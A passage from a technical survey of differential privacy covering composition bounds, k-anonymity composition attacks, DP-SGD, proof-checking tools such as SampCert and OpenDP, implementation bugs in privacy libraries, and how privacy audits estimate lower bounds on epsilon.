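Their proof reduces every case to randomised response. For any one pair of neighbouring datasets, post-processing the output of a slightly modified randomised response can reproduce the output of any (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism. The worst combination of k mechanisms is therefore a series of k randomised responses. Each response is either truthful or false, which gives 2^k patterns. If every response has the same ε, only the number of truthful ones matters, and the formula needs at most k + 1 terms. If the ε values differ, the formula has a term for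 every pattern, which is about 1.1 trillion for 40 mechanisms.

Murtagh and Vadhan proved that computing this optimum exactly is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even when every δ is 0 and the ε values have a small total. They also found a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the optimum as closely as the user likes, and built it into a tool that helps researchers divide a total ε among the statistics they want to publish from a sensitive dataset. In practice, using the approximation instead of the exact optimum adds perhaps 0.01 to ε. For arbitrary loop-free programs, however, even estimating ε roughly is NP-hard.

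### k-anonymity

An earlier definition of privacy, k-anonymity, is easy to check but has no comparable composition rule. It addresses the risk that a table can identify people even after their names are removed. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, gender and postal code together single out 87 per cent of the US population. Researchers call such a combination of columns a quasi-identifier. A table is k-anonymous if every row shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 other rows. Publishers usually achieve this by making values less exact, for example by replacing an age of 28 with "under 30". A program checking the table only has to group the matching rows and count the rows in each group.

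Two k-anonymous tables can together reveal what neither reveals alone. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of two hospitals in the same city that publish discharge records independently. One table is 4-anonymous and the other 6-anonymous. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, where she lives, and that she recently visited both hospitals. Four records in one table and six in the other could be hers. AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups, so the employer can infer that Alice has it.

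Ganta and colleagues tested this attack on two census datasets, of 30,162 and 70,187 people, with occupation as the sensitive column. They drew two subsets from each dataset, with 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the subsets separately. With k = 5, the attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12 per cent of the people in both subsets for the smaller dataset and about 60 per cent for the larger one. It narrowed the occupation to at most four possibilities for about 95 per cent of those people in the larger dataset.

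These figures assume that an attacker can tell which group a person belongs to. Some anonymisation methods always allow this. For one that does not, a simple guess was right for about 70 per cent of people. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness, two stricter versions of k-anonymity, also restrict how the sensitive values are distributed within each group, but they still leaked. Ganta and colleagues acknowledge that these schemes were not designed for independent releases. But a hospital cannot easily prevent such releases, because it would have to know what every other organisation publishes about its patients.

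If both hospitals had published differentially private statistics at ε = 0.5, the total privacy loss for a patient of both would be at most ε = 1.0, and neither hospital would need to know about the other. The guarantee also limits how much one hospital's release adds to that loss when the other publishes carelessly.

k-anonymity has another weakness, which also comes from what makes it easy to check. It is a property of the released table and says nothing about the procedure that produced it, yet an attacker can learn from the procedure. Suppose that k = 2 and the publisher never blurs a value more than necessary. If two patients appear together with the age "30 to 34", they cannot be the same age, or the table would give it exactly. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022) develops this idea into attacks that undo the blurring, and proves that for some data distributions every such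 minimal procedure is vulnerable. The attacks work even if every column counts as part of the quasi-identifier. The proof uses specially constructed distributions, so it does not show that an attacker could reverse any particular hospital's table. It does show that k-anonymity protects people only under assumptions about the data, which differential privacy does not need.

### Training a model with DP-SGD

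Composition also lets us prove privacy for programs whose output nobody could analyse directly, such as training a neural network. Training consists of thousands of small adjustments to the model's parameters. For each training example, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error on that example. An unusual example can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so an ordinary training step has no finite sensitivity.

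DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, fixes this by limiting how much each example can contribute. Abadi and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), and Google later used it to train the language model VaultGemma. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch by including each training example independently with a small probability q.
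2. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch separately. If its length is more than a fixed limit C, scale it down to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and use the result to adjust the model.
5. Add the privacy loss of this step to the running total, and stop training before the total exceeds the chosen limit.

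If C = 1, clipping turns the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, into (0.6, 0.8). Adding or removing any one example then changes the sum of the clipped gradients by a vector of length at most C. This bound serves the same purpose as sensitivity in the Laplace mechanism. Gaussian noise suits long lists of numbers because the amount needed depends on the length of the change as a vector, but it requires a positive δ.

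Random sampling reduces the privacy loss further. If q is 1 per cent, a given example is left out of about 99 per cent of the steps, and an attacker does not know which ones. Each step starts from the model produced by the previous steps, but composition still applies because it allows later mechanisms to depend on earlier outputs. The final model is post-processing of the noisy sums, so people can query it as often as they like without increasing ε. The proof does not depend on what the network has learned.

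The proved bound on total privacy loss depends heavily on how carefully the trainer adds up the loss from each step. Advanced composition summarises each step by one ε and one δ, which discards much of what is known about Gaussian noise. Abadi and colleagues introduced an accounting method that tracks the distribution of the privacy loss in more detail. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, it lowered the proved ε from 9.34 to 1.26 without any change to the training run.

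The guarantee protects single training examples unless the trainer defines neighbouring datasets differently, so someone who contributed a hundred documents gets much weaker protection. Clipping and noise also make the model less accurate.

### Tools that assemble the proof

The rules are simple, but applying them by hand to a long program is tedious and easy to get wrong. The Fuzz language's type checker automates the work by treating differential privacy as a sensitivity bound. It measures the distance between two output distributions by the largest logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A program is ε-differentially private if changing one record moves its output distribution by at most ε, so the same rules can track both sensitivity and privacy.

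To count the patients over 40, a Fuzz program filters the records, counts those that remain and adds noise. Changing one input record changes at most one record after filtering, so the filter has sensitivity 1. The count also has sensitivity 1. When a program applies one function to the result of another, the checker multiplies their sensitivities, which gives 1 × 1 = 1 here. If a program uses the data in two places, the checker adds the two contributions, which corresponds to basic composition.

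DFuzz, the successor to Fuzz, also accepts many programs in which the number of loop rounds is an input, because its types can contain variables. Barthe and colleagues describe a program that counts how many records fall below each cut-off value in a list and adds noise to every count. DFuzz can prove that the program's total privacy loss is i · ε for a list of any length i.

Another approach, used in the tool CertiPriv, is to reason about two copies of a program running side by side on neighbouring datasets. The proofs use couplings, which link the random choices of the two copies without changing either copy's own distribution. The version for privacy also allows a bounded mismatch, which the proof counts as privacy loss. When both copies add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to a number, the prover may assume that the two noisy results are equal, with a privacy loss of ε times the difference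 between the exact numbers. If the copies hold the counts 412 and 413 and ε is 0.5, the loss is 0.5. Both copies then hold the same number, so any further calculation on it adds no loss. If the final outputs are equal and the losses add up to at most ε, the program is ε-differentially private.

This method can prove bounds that depend on how an algorithm organises its noise. Suppose a clinic publishes a running total of infections every day for a year, and each person can change one day's figure by at most 1. That change affects every later total, so if the clinic adds separate noise to each total, basic composition gives a privacy loss of up to 365ε. The SmartSum algorithm adds noise once to each day's figure and once to the sum of each block of days, then builds every running total from these noisy pieces. Each person affects only two pieces, so the loss is 2ε. With blocks of 19 days, every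 total uses fewer than 40 pieces, so the totals remain fairly accurate. Barthe and colleagues outline the CertiPriv proof of the 2ε bound. They also describe HOARe², a type system that can state relations between two runs of a program and handle every DFuzz program that terminates.

PINQ, a query system by Frank McSherry, tracks the privacy loss while a program runs rather than analysing the program in advance, and it stops the computation when the budget is used up.

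OpenDP, a project that grew out of the same Harvard research as Murtagh and Vadhan's tool, offers a library of parts for programmers to connect. Parts that only transform data, such as a filter or a capped sum, come with a rule for how much they can magnify a change in their input. Parts that add noise come with a rule that converts the size of the change into a privacy loss. When a programmer connects two parts, the library combines their rules automatically. Contributors write proofs for the parts and others review the proofs, so the guarantee depends on careful reviewers as well as correct code.

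### SampCert

Most of these tools take the composition theorems as given and assume a perfect source of Laplace or Gaussian noise. Real noise generators have had flaws that leaked private data. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2025) presents SampCert, a library containing proofs of both the theorems and the correctness of its noise generators. SampCert is written in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, so people write the proofs and a program checks every step.

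SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof. Some of them establish general rules, including post-processing and composition, for both pure differential privacy and zero-concentrated differential privacy, which bounds a kind of average privacy loss and works well with Gaussian noise. A programmer can use these shared rules alone to write a single proof that a mechanism is private under both definitions. The library's proof for a histogram takes fewer than 50 lines. Each of the n bars gets enough noise to limit its privacy loss to ε/n, so by composition the total loss is at most ε.

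Another part is the sampler, which produces the noise. Ordinary floating-point numbers can only approximate the Laplace distribution, so SampCert uses a whole-number version that a computer can sample exactly. For a count with ε = 0.5, the noise is 0 with probability 24.5 per cent, and +1 or −1 with probability 14.9 per cent each. De Medeiros and colleagues prove that their code generates noise with exactly these probabilities, assuming perfectly random input bytes. They do the same for a whole-number version of the Gaussian distribution, whose privacy proof requires Fourier analysis from Lean's mathematics library.

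The samplers contain loops that can run for any number of rounds, so testing could not cover every case. The proof handles each possible output separately, showing that the output's probability reaches the correct value after a certain number of rounds and then stays there. For a loop that repeats a random trial until the first failure, the probability of the output n reaches its final value within n + 1 rounds, and induction proves this for every n.

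SampCert contains two Laplace samplers, one faster for small amounts of noise and the other for large amounts. Both are proved to have the same distribution, so the program can switch between them without affecting privacy. The Gaussian sampler built on them was more than twice as fast as the Python code published with the algorithm it implements.

SampCert's proofs have limits. They assume that the random bytes it gets from the operating system are uniform and independent. To run the library directly, users have to trust the Lean compiler and 57 lines of C++ that connect the library to the machine. Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead translates the samplers into the language Dafny and then into Python, and Lean does not check that translation. The proofs also do not rule out that a sampler's running time reveals something about the noise. And because SampCert represents a dataset as a plain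 list, it cannot express guarantees for groups of people.

According to the project's public description, *SampCert* (Tristan, 2024), the library runs in AWS Clean Rooms Differential Privacy. Clean Rooms lets companies analyse their combined data without showing each other the records. But de Medeiros and colleagues say that AWS has deployed only the samplers, not the verified queries. The proofs therefore cover the shape of the noise but not the code that decides how much noise a customer's query needs. If that code underestimates a query's sensitivity, the noise will be too small even if it is sampled perfectly.

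### Private programs that the tools reject

People often object that these tools reject valid programs and force programmers to rewrite their code. Gaboardi and colleagues point out that some useful private programs are not combinations of private parts. The sparse vector technique is an example. Suppose an analyst asks which of 1,000 queries exceed a threshold, and only three do. Composition adds up the privacy loss for all 1,000 answers, but the algorithm's real loss depends only on the number of queries above the threshold. A tool that relies only on composition would have to reject the claim of a smaller loss or require far more noise than necessary.

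Even when a tool accepts a program, the privacy loss it certifies may be too high. CertiPriv's basic rule for loops gives too large a bound for SmartSum. Proving the 2ε bound requires first rewriting the program into an equivalent form and then using a more advanced rule. None of the three approaches that Barthe and colleagues surveyed in 2016 supported advanced composition, so a program with many queries needed more noise than the best available theorem required.

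Barthe and colleagues reply that checking programs by hand is worse because it becomes infeasible for large programs, while proved parts let programmers who are not privacy experts write private software. Newer tools also accept more programs. The languages Duet and Jazz, for example, support several definitions of privacy, including zero-concentrated differential privacy. De Medeiros and colleagues describe the remaining restrictions as a tradeoff for automation. Lean accepts any valid proof but requires someone to write it.

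An expert can also prove an unusual algorithm private by hand and add it to the library as a new part. SampCert does this with a version of the sparse vector technique for queries fixed in advance. Its general rules cannot prove the algorithm private, so de Medeiros and colleagues wrote a separate proof, and larger programs can now use the algorithm. This largely answers the complaint about rejected programs, but rewriting existing systems still takes work. AWS could adopt the samplers easily because its noise generation was already a self-contained component, but it kept its own query code, which is built into a highly optimised database.

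## How running code departs from the proof

A privacy guarantee can fail because the proof contains a mistake, or because the program people run differs from the algorithm the proof describes.

### Wrong proofs of the sparse vector technique

*Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2017) compares published versions of the technique and shows that several are not private. One correct version looks for the first query whose answer exceeds a threshold. It adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold once, and fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to each query's answer. It reports "below" until a noisy answer reaches the noisy threshold, then reports "above" and stops.

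For queries with sensitivity 1, the proof pairs each run on a dataset D with a run on its neighbour D′ that gives the same reports. The noisy threshold is 1 higher in the paired run, and no answer rises by more than 1 from D to D′, so every "below" stays "below". Raising the threshold has a privacy loss of ε/2, however many "below" reports there are. The answer that was "above" may be 1 lower on D′ and must reach a threshold 1 higher, so its noise must be 2 higher. This adds another ε/2, for a total of ε.

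One faulty version adds noise only to the threshold. The argument about "below" reports still works, so the version looks plausible, but the query reported as "above" has no noise of its own to offset the change. Suppose the data covers one person, the threshold is 0, and the first query counts left-handed people and the second counts right-handed people. If she is right-handed, the answers are 0 and 1, and the program reports "below, above" whenever the noisy threshold falls between 0 and 1. If she is left-handed, the answers are 1 and 0, and the same reports are impossible because the noisy threshold would have to be both above 1 and no higher than 0. Anyone who sees "below, above" therefore knows that she is right-handed, so the program is not private for any finite ε.

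Another faulty version publishes the noisy answer instead of the word "above". The noisy threshold cannot be higher than the published number, so the proof can no longer raise the threshold by 1 in every run. The programmer can fix this by drawing fresh noise for the published number and adding the privacy loss from releasing it to the total.

### Real numbers and machine numbers

The proof for the Laplace mechanism treats the noise as a real number with unlimited digits. Mironov (2012) showed in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* that the usual floating-point implementation breaks the guarantee. The standard format has 53 significant binary digits, so representable numbers are closer together near zero. They are 2⁻⁵³ apart between 1/2 and 1, but only 2⁻⁵⁶ apart around 0.1.

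Suppose a hospital publishes a noisy count of patients with a rare disease, and the result is close to 0.1. If the true count is 0, the result is just the noise, which can have binary digits as fine as 2⁻⁵⁶. If the true count is 1, the noise was about −0.9. A number of that size has no digits finer than 2⁻⁵³, so neither does the sum. A result near 0.1 with a nonzero digit finer than 2⁻⁵³ can therefore come only from a count of 0. When the count is 0, about seven in eight results near 0.1 have such a digit.

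When the true count is 0, ε = 0.5 and the noise comes from a standard generator, someone who looks only at results between 0 and 0.5 can rule out a count of 1 in about 7.5 per cent of releases. Under the proof, which has δ = 0, this should never happen.

Discrete samplers, such as those in SampCert, avoid the problem by producing whole-number noise. Computers add whole numbers exactly, and every whole number is a possible result whether the true count is 412 or 413. For quantities that aren't whole numbers, the program must first round the exact answer to a grid, and the programmer must account for the rounding when calculating the sensitivity. For example, 0.4 and 0.6 differ by 0.2, but after rounding to whole numbers they differ by 1.

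### Miscalculated sensitivity

*Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries and How to Fix Them* (Casacuberta et al., 2022) shows that widely used libraries underestimate the sensitivity of even simple sums. The textbook sensitivity of a sum assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer's number formats have limits. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, and on many systems adding 1 to it gives −2,147,483,648. One person who contributes a value of 1 can then change the sum by more than 4 billion, while the noise is only large enough to hide a change of 1.

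Special floating-point values cause similar trouble. Programs often limit each person's contribution by checking whether a value is above a maximum or below a minimum. NaN ("not a number") fails both comparisons, so it can pass through unchanged, and a sum that includes it is also NaN, whatever noise the program adds. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) fed NaN and infinite values to several privacy libraries. Many crashed or let the values through to the output, and only Google's library handled them correctly throughout.

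Other errors are ordinary bugs. Diffprivlib, IBM's privacy library, has a linear regression tool that needs the largest possible square of each input variable. Cebere and colleagues found that it squared only the variable's lower bound. For ages between 0 and 100, this gives a sensitivity of 0 instead of 10,000, so the tool adds no noise.

They found another bug in JAM, an algorithm for producing synthetic data, which scores its options by subtracting one error measure from another. Replacing one person's record can change each measure by 2, and the changes can go in opposite directions, so the score has a sensitivity of 4. The original research code used 4, but the version in the Private-PGM library used a smaller number. The bug apparently arose when programmers moved the code, so checking the published proof would not have revealed it.

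### Shuffled batches with a proof for random samples

The proof for DP-SGD assumes that training examples enter each batch independently, which researchers call Poisson sampling. Most implementations instead shuffle the dataset, cut it into batches of equal size and go through them in order. Shuffling is faster when the data does not fit in memory, and Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, which much machine-learning software handles slowly or not at all. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that they shuffled in practice but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. It then became common to train with shuffling and report the ε for Poisson sampling.

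Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that Poisson sampling and shuffling can give very different privacy guarantees. They treat training as a series of noisy sums and allow the worst possible contribution from each example. For one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling and above 10.99 for shuffling, which is almost the same as for batches in a fixed order. The bound on the ratio of probabilities rises from about 7 to almost 60,000. With more noise, at σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

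Shuffling gives weaker privacy than Poisson sampling here because each example appears in exactly one batch, and every batch has the same size. An attacker can therefore use the batches without the target's record to help find the one that contains it. Suppose each batch has 100 examples, and everyone except the target contributes −1. Batches without her record sum to −100. Her batch sums to −98 if she contributes +1, or to −99 if a blank record takes her place. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a batch whose sum is 2 higher than the rest often stands out even among 10,000 batches. Under Poisson sampling, the other examples in a batch don't reveal whether hers is there.

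Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling is always at least as private as a fixed order, and that it has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling when ε is large enough. But this does not help a developer who wants to report a small ε.

The bound for shuffling depends on contributions chosen to be as revealing as possible, which real gradients might never be. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, therefore tested real training runs with privacy audits, which use repeated runs to find a lower bound on the true ε. For a small image classifier trained on pictures of clothing with a reported ε of 1.0, the audit showed that the true ε was at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000, it showed only that the true ε was at least 0.96, which is consistent with the reported value but does not confirm it. Across all their tests of standard shuffling, the measured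 ε was up to four times the reported one.

Programs that take shortcuts when shuffling data leak more than those that shuffle it fully. Some shuffle only part of the data at a time, and others form the batches first and shuffle only their order. Annamalai and colleagues found such shortcuts in 2.6 per cent of public code repositories for ordinary, non-private training. For a reported ε of 0.1, they measured an ε of at least 0.29 with partial shuffling and 1.00 when only the batch order was shuffled.

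Researchers note that many of the gaps between measured and reported leakage appear only with small batches and strong attackers, who can insert their own gradients into the training run. A company that trains with large batches may therefore leak no more than it reports. But differential privacy must hold against every attacker, so the company cannot cite the proof for Poisson sampling if its code samples batches another way.

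### Dividing by the size of the dataset

DP-SGD usually divides the noisy sum of gradients by the expected batch size, Nq, where N is the number of training examples and q is the sampling probability. The standard proof treats this division as post-processing. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that this treatment is wrong when the divisor depends on the data. If neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record, the program divides by Nq for one and (N + 1)q for the other.

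The division shrinks the noise along with the sum, so the noise is slightly narrower for the larger dataset. An attacker who knows the gradients can subtract them and measure how widely the noise varies. Each of the model's n parameters has its own independent noise, so a large model gives the attacker many measurements. The two widths differ by about one part in N, and the attacker can estimate the width to within about one part in √(2n). The difference is therefore about √(2n)/N times the measurement error. Increasing σ does not hide the difference, because it widens the noise for both datasets in the same proportion.

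For a model with 26,010 parameters and only four training examples, this ratio is about 57, so the attacker can tell the datasets apart with near certainty. For a model with 1,485,217 parameters and 59,999 examples, it is about 0.03, so a single step lets the attacker do only slightly better than guessing blindly. That leakage may still be more than the standard proof allows.

Wang and colleagues prove that when q = 1, meaning every batch contains the whole dataset, a large enough model leaks more than the standard guarantee allows. For smaller q, they show only that their method of proof gives a weaker guarantee than the standard one. That method gives the attacker extra information about which examples were in the batch, so the true leakage may be lower. They call these cases potential violations.

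Their audits of four published training methods all found more leakage than the standard guarantee permits. But the neighbouring datasets had four and five records, and each audit covered a single training step, because the test requires too much computation for larger datasets. The audits confirm that the effect exists but do not measure it at the scale of normal training.

Opacus, Meta's library for private training, rounds the expected batch size down to a whole number. Most neighbouring datasets then have the same divisor, and Wang and colleagues accept that the standard guarantee holds for them. With q = 0.005, the divisor changes only once every 200 records, but the effect is much larger when it does. Going from 140,199 to 140,200 records raises the divisor from 700 to 701, a change of one part in 700 instead of one in 140,000. For the model with 1,485,217 parameters, this makes the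 ratio of difference to measurement error about 2.5 at every step. An earlier bug report by Cebere described a small dataset for which Opacus reported an ε of about 1.2 and an audit measured about 2.5.

The objection disappears if the divisor is a public constant. Both datasets then have the same divisor, so the division is post-processing and is equivalent to changing the learning rate, as Chua and colleagues point out. But treating the dataset's size as public also requires a definition of neighbours that keeps the size fixed. If neighbours differ by replacing one record with any other, the sum of clipped gradients can change by twice the clipping limit, so training needs roughly twice as much noise for the same ε. Researchers often avoid this extra noise by using zero-out adjacency, in which a blank record with a gradient of zero replaces one person's record. The size stays the same and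 the sum changes by at most the clipping limit, so the standard ε holds.

Early versions of Opacus divided by the actual size of each batch, which is not justified even when the dataset size is public. Under Poisson sampling, the batch is larger by one whenever it includes the target's record, so its size gives the attacker information about whether that record was sampled. The standard proof assumes the attacker does not have this information.

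Wang and colleagues have therefore identified a real flaw in software that is meant to hide whether a person is in the dataset but calculates the divisor from the dataset's size. The flaw does not affect DP-SGD with a fixed public divisor. Cebere and colleagues also list the Opacus calculation as a defect. They recommend that libraries either ask users to state the dataset size or estimate it privately and count the resulting privacy loss.

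### Replaying a program on a neighbouring dataset

Re:cord-play, a testing tool by Cebere and colleagues, looks for such errors by comparing what happens inside a program on two neighbouring datasets. Developers first mark the functions that add noise, such as the Laplace mechanism. The test then has three steps:

1. Run the program on a dataset D. At each call to a marked function, record its input, settings and output, and the state of the random number generator.
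2. Run the program on a neighbouring dataset D′. At each marked call, return the output recorded for D instead of computing a new one, and restore the recorded state of the random number generator.
3. Compare the two runs.

Both runs receive the same noisy outputs and the same random numbers, so any difference between them comes from the data. The inputs to a marked function may differ by at most the sensitivity the program declares. The sequence of calls must be the same, and so must any other values the developers have marked as independent of the data. A difference in either means private data has reached a part of the program without noise being added first.

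Suppose a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1. If D has three records and D′ has four, the inputs to the Laplace mechanism are 6 and 8. They differ by 2, which exceeds the sensitivity, so the tool reports an error and identifies the call that caused it. This takes two runs, whereas a statistical audit may need thousands. When developers don't trust a marked function itself, an extended version of the tool runs that function many times on the two recorded inputs to estimate its privacy loss.

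Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and report 13 violations, although their results table shows 12 defects in eight libraries. One of these defects, in SmartNoise SQL, makes the software overstate the privacy loss, which reduces accuracy but does not leak data. They found no defects in the parts of OpenDP, JAX Privacy, PipelineDP and Google's library that they tested. They stopped at the first defect they found in each implementation, so the faulty ones may contain more.

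One defect was in the SmartNoise SDK, a toolkit developed by Microsoft and the OpenDP project. Its function for private covariances, which measure how variables move together, makes a copy of the data with extreme values limited. It calculates the sensitivity for this copy but computes the covariance from the original data. One person with an enormous income can therefore change the result by any amount, while the noise stays the same. Re:cord-play detected this when the neighbouring dataset contained large outliers, because the inputs to the noise function differed by more than the declared sensitivity.

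Another was in Diffprivlib's logistic regression, which sorts records into classes. The program builds its list of classes from the labels in the training data. If only one patient has a particular diagnosis, removing her record removes the class, and the program makes a different sequence of calls. The list of classes therefore reveals that someone in the data has the diagnosis, however much noise the program adds to the rest of the model. Users can avoid this by supplying the list of possible diagnoses themselves.

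The tool also found an accounting error in MOSTLY AI's synthetic data software. For some columns, the program runs two noisy procedures, each with a privacy loss of ε, but records only one, so it counts a loss of ε when the total is 2ε.

Cebere and colleagues call their method "sound but not complete", meaning that the defects it reports are real but it can miss others. Because it can pass a faulty program, it is not sound in the sense used for checkers that approve programs. A program that passes has shown no violation on the datasets and execution paths tested. For example, an error that occurs in one run out of 10,000 may never come up during the test.

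The results also depend on developers marking the right functions and the values that should not depend on the data. The tool must control the program's random numbers, so it cannot be used on programs that draw them from special hardware, and it does not yet work on systems spread over many machines. It also requires access to the code, which an outside auditor may not have.

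## What testing from outside can show

An auditor who cannot read a mechanism's code can still run the mechanism on datasets she chooses and study the outputs. Enough runs can refute a false privacy claim, but no number of runs can prove that a claim is true, because the worst behaviour may be too rare to have appeared yet.

Suppose a company claims ε = 1 and δ = 0 for a mechanism that, as in Dwork's example, prints the whole database with probability one in a million. An auditor who runs it 10,000 times has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the database printed. For a 95 per cent chance, she needs about 3 million runs.

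One printout can be enough to show that a privacy claim is almost certainly false. Suppose a tester puts a random 100-digit number in one person's record, and the mechanism prints it. Without that record, the mechanism could print the number only by an extremely unlikely coincidence, and under the claim, including the record can make this at most 2.7 times as likely.

If a tester sees nothing unusual in 10,000 runs, she can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the leak has a probability below about 0.03 per cent, which is 300 times its true probability. This conclusion applies only to the datasets she tried.

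### The cost of verifying by sampling

In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) calculated how many runs a general test would need. Their tester receives a privacy claim and a tolerance α. It must accept any mechanism that meets the claim, and reject any that misses it by more than α, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. It may give either answer for mechanisms in between.

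They proved that any such tester can also serve as an attack. Suppose a mechanism misses the claim by more than α, and two neighbouring datasets D and D′ show the violation. An attacker has r outputs, all from D or all from D′, and wants to know which. She runs the mechanism r times on D and gives both batches to the tester. If her original outputs came from D, the two batches have the same distribution, as they would for a perfectly private mechanism, so the tester should accept. If they came from D′, the tester should reject. The tester's answer therefore identifies the dataset at least two times out of three.

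Gilbert and McMillan conclude that any guarantee that can be verified efficiently can also be broken efficiently. The attack works on a mechanism that fails the guarantee, and their theorem doesn't provide a way to break one that meets it. The theorem also implies that a test with few runs can only enforce a weak guarantee, where every mechanism that violates it leaks enough for a few outputs to reveal the violation.

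Randomised response shows that stronger guarantees take more runs to test. At ε = 0.02, each answer has a 50.5 per cent chance of being truthful, so an attacker needs about 1,850 answers from one respondent to identify the truth two times out of three. Any tester that separates ε = 0.01 from ε = 0.02 needs at least that many runs per dataset. At ε = 2, each answer has an 88 per cent chance of being truthful, so this argument does not rule out a quick test that separates ε = 1 from ε = 2.

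No test based on a fixed number of runs can verify pure differential privacy. Suppose an output has probability one in a billion on D and one in a billion billion on D′. The ratio is a billion, so ε is at least 20.7, but a tester is unlikely ever to see that output. However many runs the tester makes, a mechanism can still violate the guarantee on an even rarer output.

A positive δ makes testing possible because it allows sufficiently rare violations. If the tester has no information about the mechanism, the number of runs per dataset must still grow with 1/α² and almost in proportion to n, the number of possible outputs. Gilbert and McMillan's tester needs on the order of n/α² runs for a fixed ε. A mechanism that applies randomised response to 30 records has about a billion possible outputs.

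Here the tolerance α is an error in δ, so a useful test needs an α about as small as δ itself. Gilbert and McMillan suggest 10⁻⁸ as a typical δ, which makes 1/δ² equal to 10¹⁶. At a million runs a second, that many runs would take more than 300 years for each dataset.

About 3 million runs are enough to catch a leak that occurs with probability one in a million if the leak is easy to recognise, such as a printout of the whole database. The square arises because a mechanism can also exceed its δ by making a common output slightly more likely, say 50.0001 per cent instead of 50, and detecting a shift that small takes on the order of a trillion runs.

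These requirements are for testing a single pair of neighbouring datasets. To cover more pairs, Gilbert and McMillan weaken the guarantee again. Their tester draws random pairs from the population and allows a small share of pairs to violate the definition. The auditor then has to know how the data is distributed, and the violations may affect unusual people, who are often the easiest to identify.

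In *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) asked whether an outsider can estimate ε instead of accepting or rejecting a stated value. They proved that, without assumptions about the mechanism, no estimator can guarantee any fixed accuracy at any fixed level of confidence, even if it decides how many samples to take as it goes.

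Estimation becomes possible if the output's probability density is smooth, meaning it changes no faster than a known rate. There can then be no sharp spike hidden in a narrow range of outputs. Laplace and Gaussian noise satisfy this condition. In tests with a version of Laplace noise, the estimator needed about 400 times fewer samples than the theorem required.

However, an outsider has to trust the provider's claim about smoothness. If the estimate contradicts the claimed ε, the provider has misstated either ε or the smoothness, but even if it agrees, the provider may have hidden a spike. Gorla and colleagues also offer a check for smoothness, but it works poorly when the true rate of change is close to the claimed one.

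### How a privacy audit works

Auditors of machine-learning systems usually set aside verification and look only for a lower bound on ε. An audit of a training program typically goes as follows:

1. Choose a dataset D and a canary, a record designed to be easy to detect, such as a picture of a 7 with the label 2. Let D′ be D plus the canary.
2. Train many models on D and many on D′, with fresh randomness each time.
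3. Measure each model's loss on the canary, which is lower the better the model predicts the canary's label. Models trained on the canary tend to have a lower loss.
4. Guess "trained with the canary" for every model whose loss is below a threshold fixed in advance.
5. Count the false positives (models from D with that guess) and the false negatives (models from D′ without it).
6. Turn the two error rates into a lower bound on ε.

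The last step uses the definition of differential privacy directly. Let S be the set of models whose loss is below the threshold. The probability of S is the true positive rate under D′ and the false positive rate under D, so

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

Solving for ε gives a lower bound. But raw rates can mislead, since a single true positive with no false positives could give an infinite ε. Auditors therefore use upper confidence limits on the error rates. With ᾱ as the limit for false positives and β̄ as the limit for false negatives, the formula in Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, is

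ε ≥ ln((1 − β̄ − δ)/ᾱ).

The auditor also calculates the bound with ᾱ and β̄ swapped and keeps the larger result.

The number of runs caps this bound, even if every guess is right. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models on each dataset and makes no errors. A true error rate of 0.3 per cent would still produce no errors in 1,000 runs about 5 per cent of the time, so she cannot rule it out at 95 per cent confidence. With 0.003 as the upper limit on both error rates, the formula gives ln(0.997/0.003), or about 5.8. (If she wants 95 per cent confidence that both limits hold at once, the bound falls to 5.6.) Her results would be consistent with a true ε of 6 or of 600.

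The number of training runs needed multiplies by about 2.7 with each additional unit of ε. Even with no errors, it takes about 8,900 models per dataset to show that ε is at least 8, and about 66,000 to show that it is at least 10. Nasr and colleagues point out that training a large model even once can cost millions of dollars.

### Backpropagation clipping

Audits work well when the claimed ε is small and the true value is much larger. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips signals inside each layer of a neural network instead of each example's finished gradient. Its developers reported 98.9 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The auditors wrote that this beat the state of the art by a factor of 30.

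Tramèr and colleagues made the canary by mislabelling a digit and adding a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They chose it from 25 candidates, using 1,000 trial models for each, and used another 2,000 models to choose the loss threshold. They then discarded all these models, because reusing them for the test would have overstated the leak.

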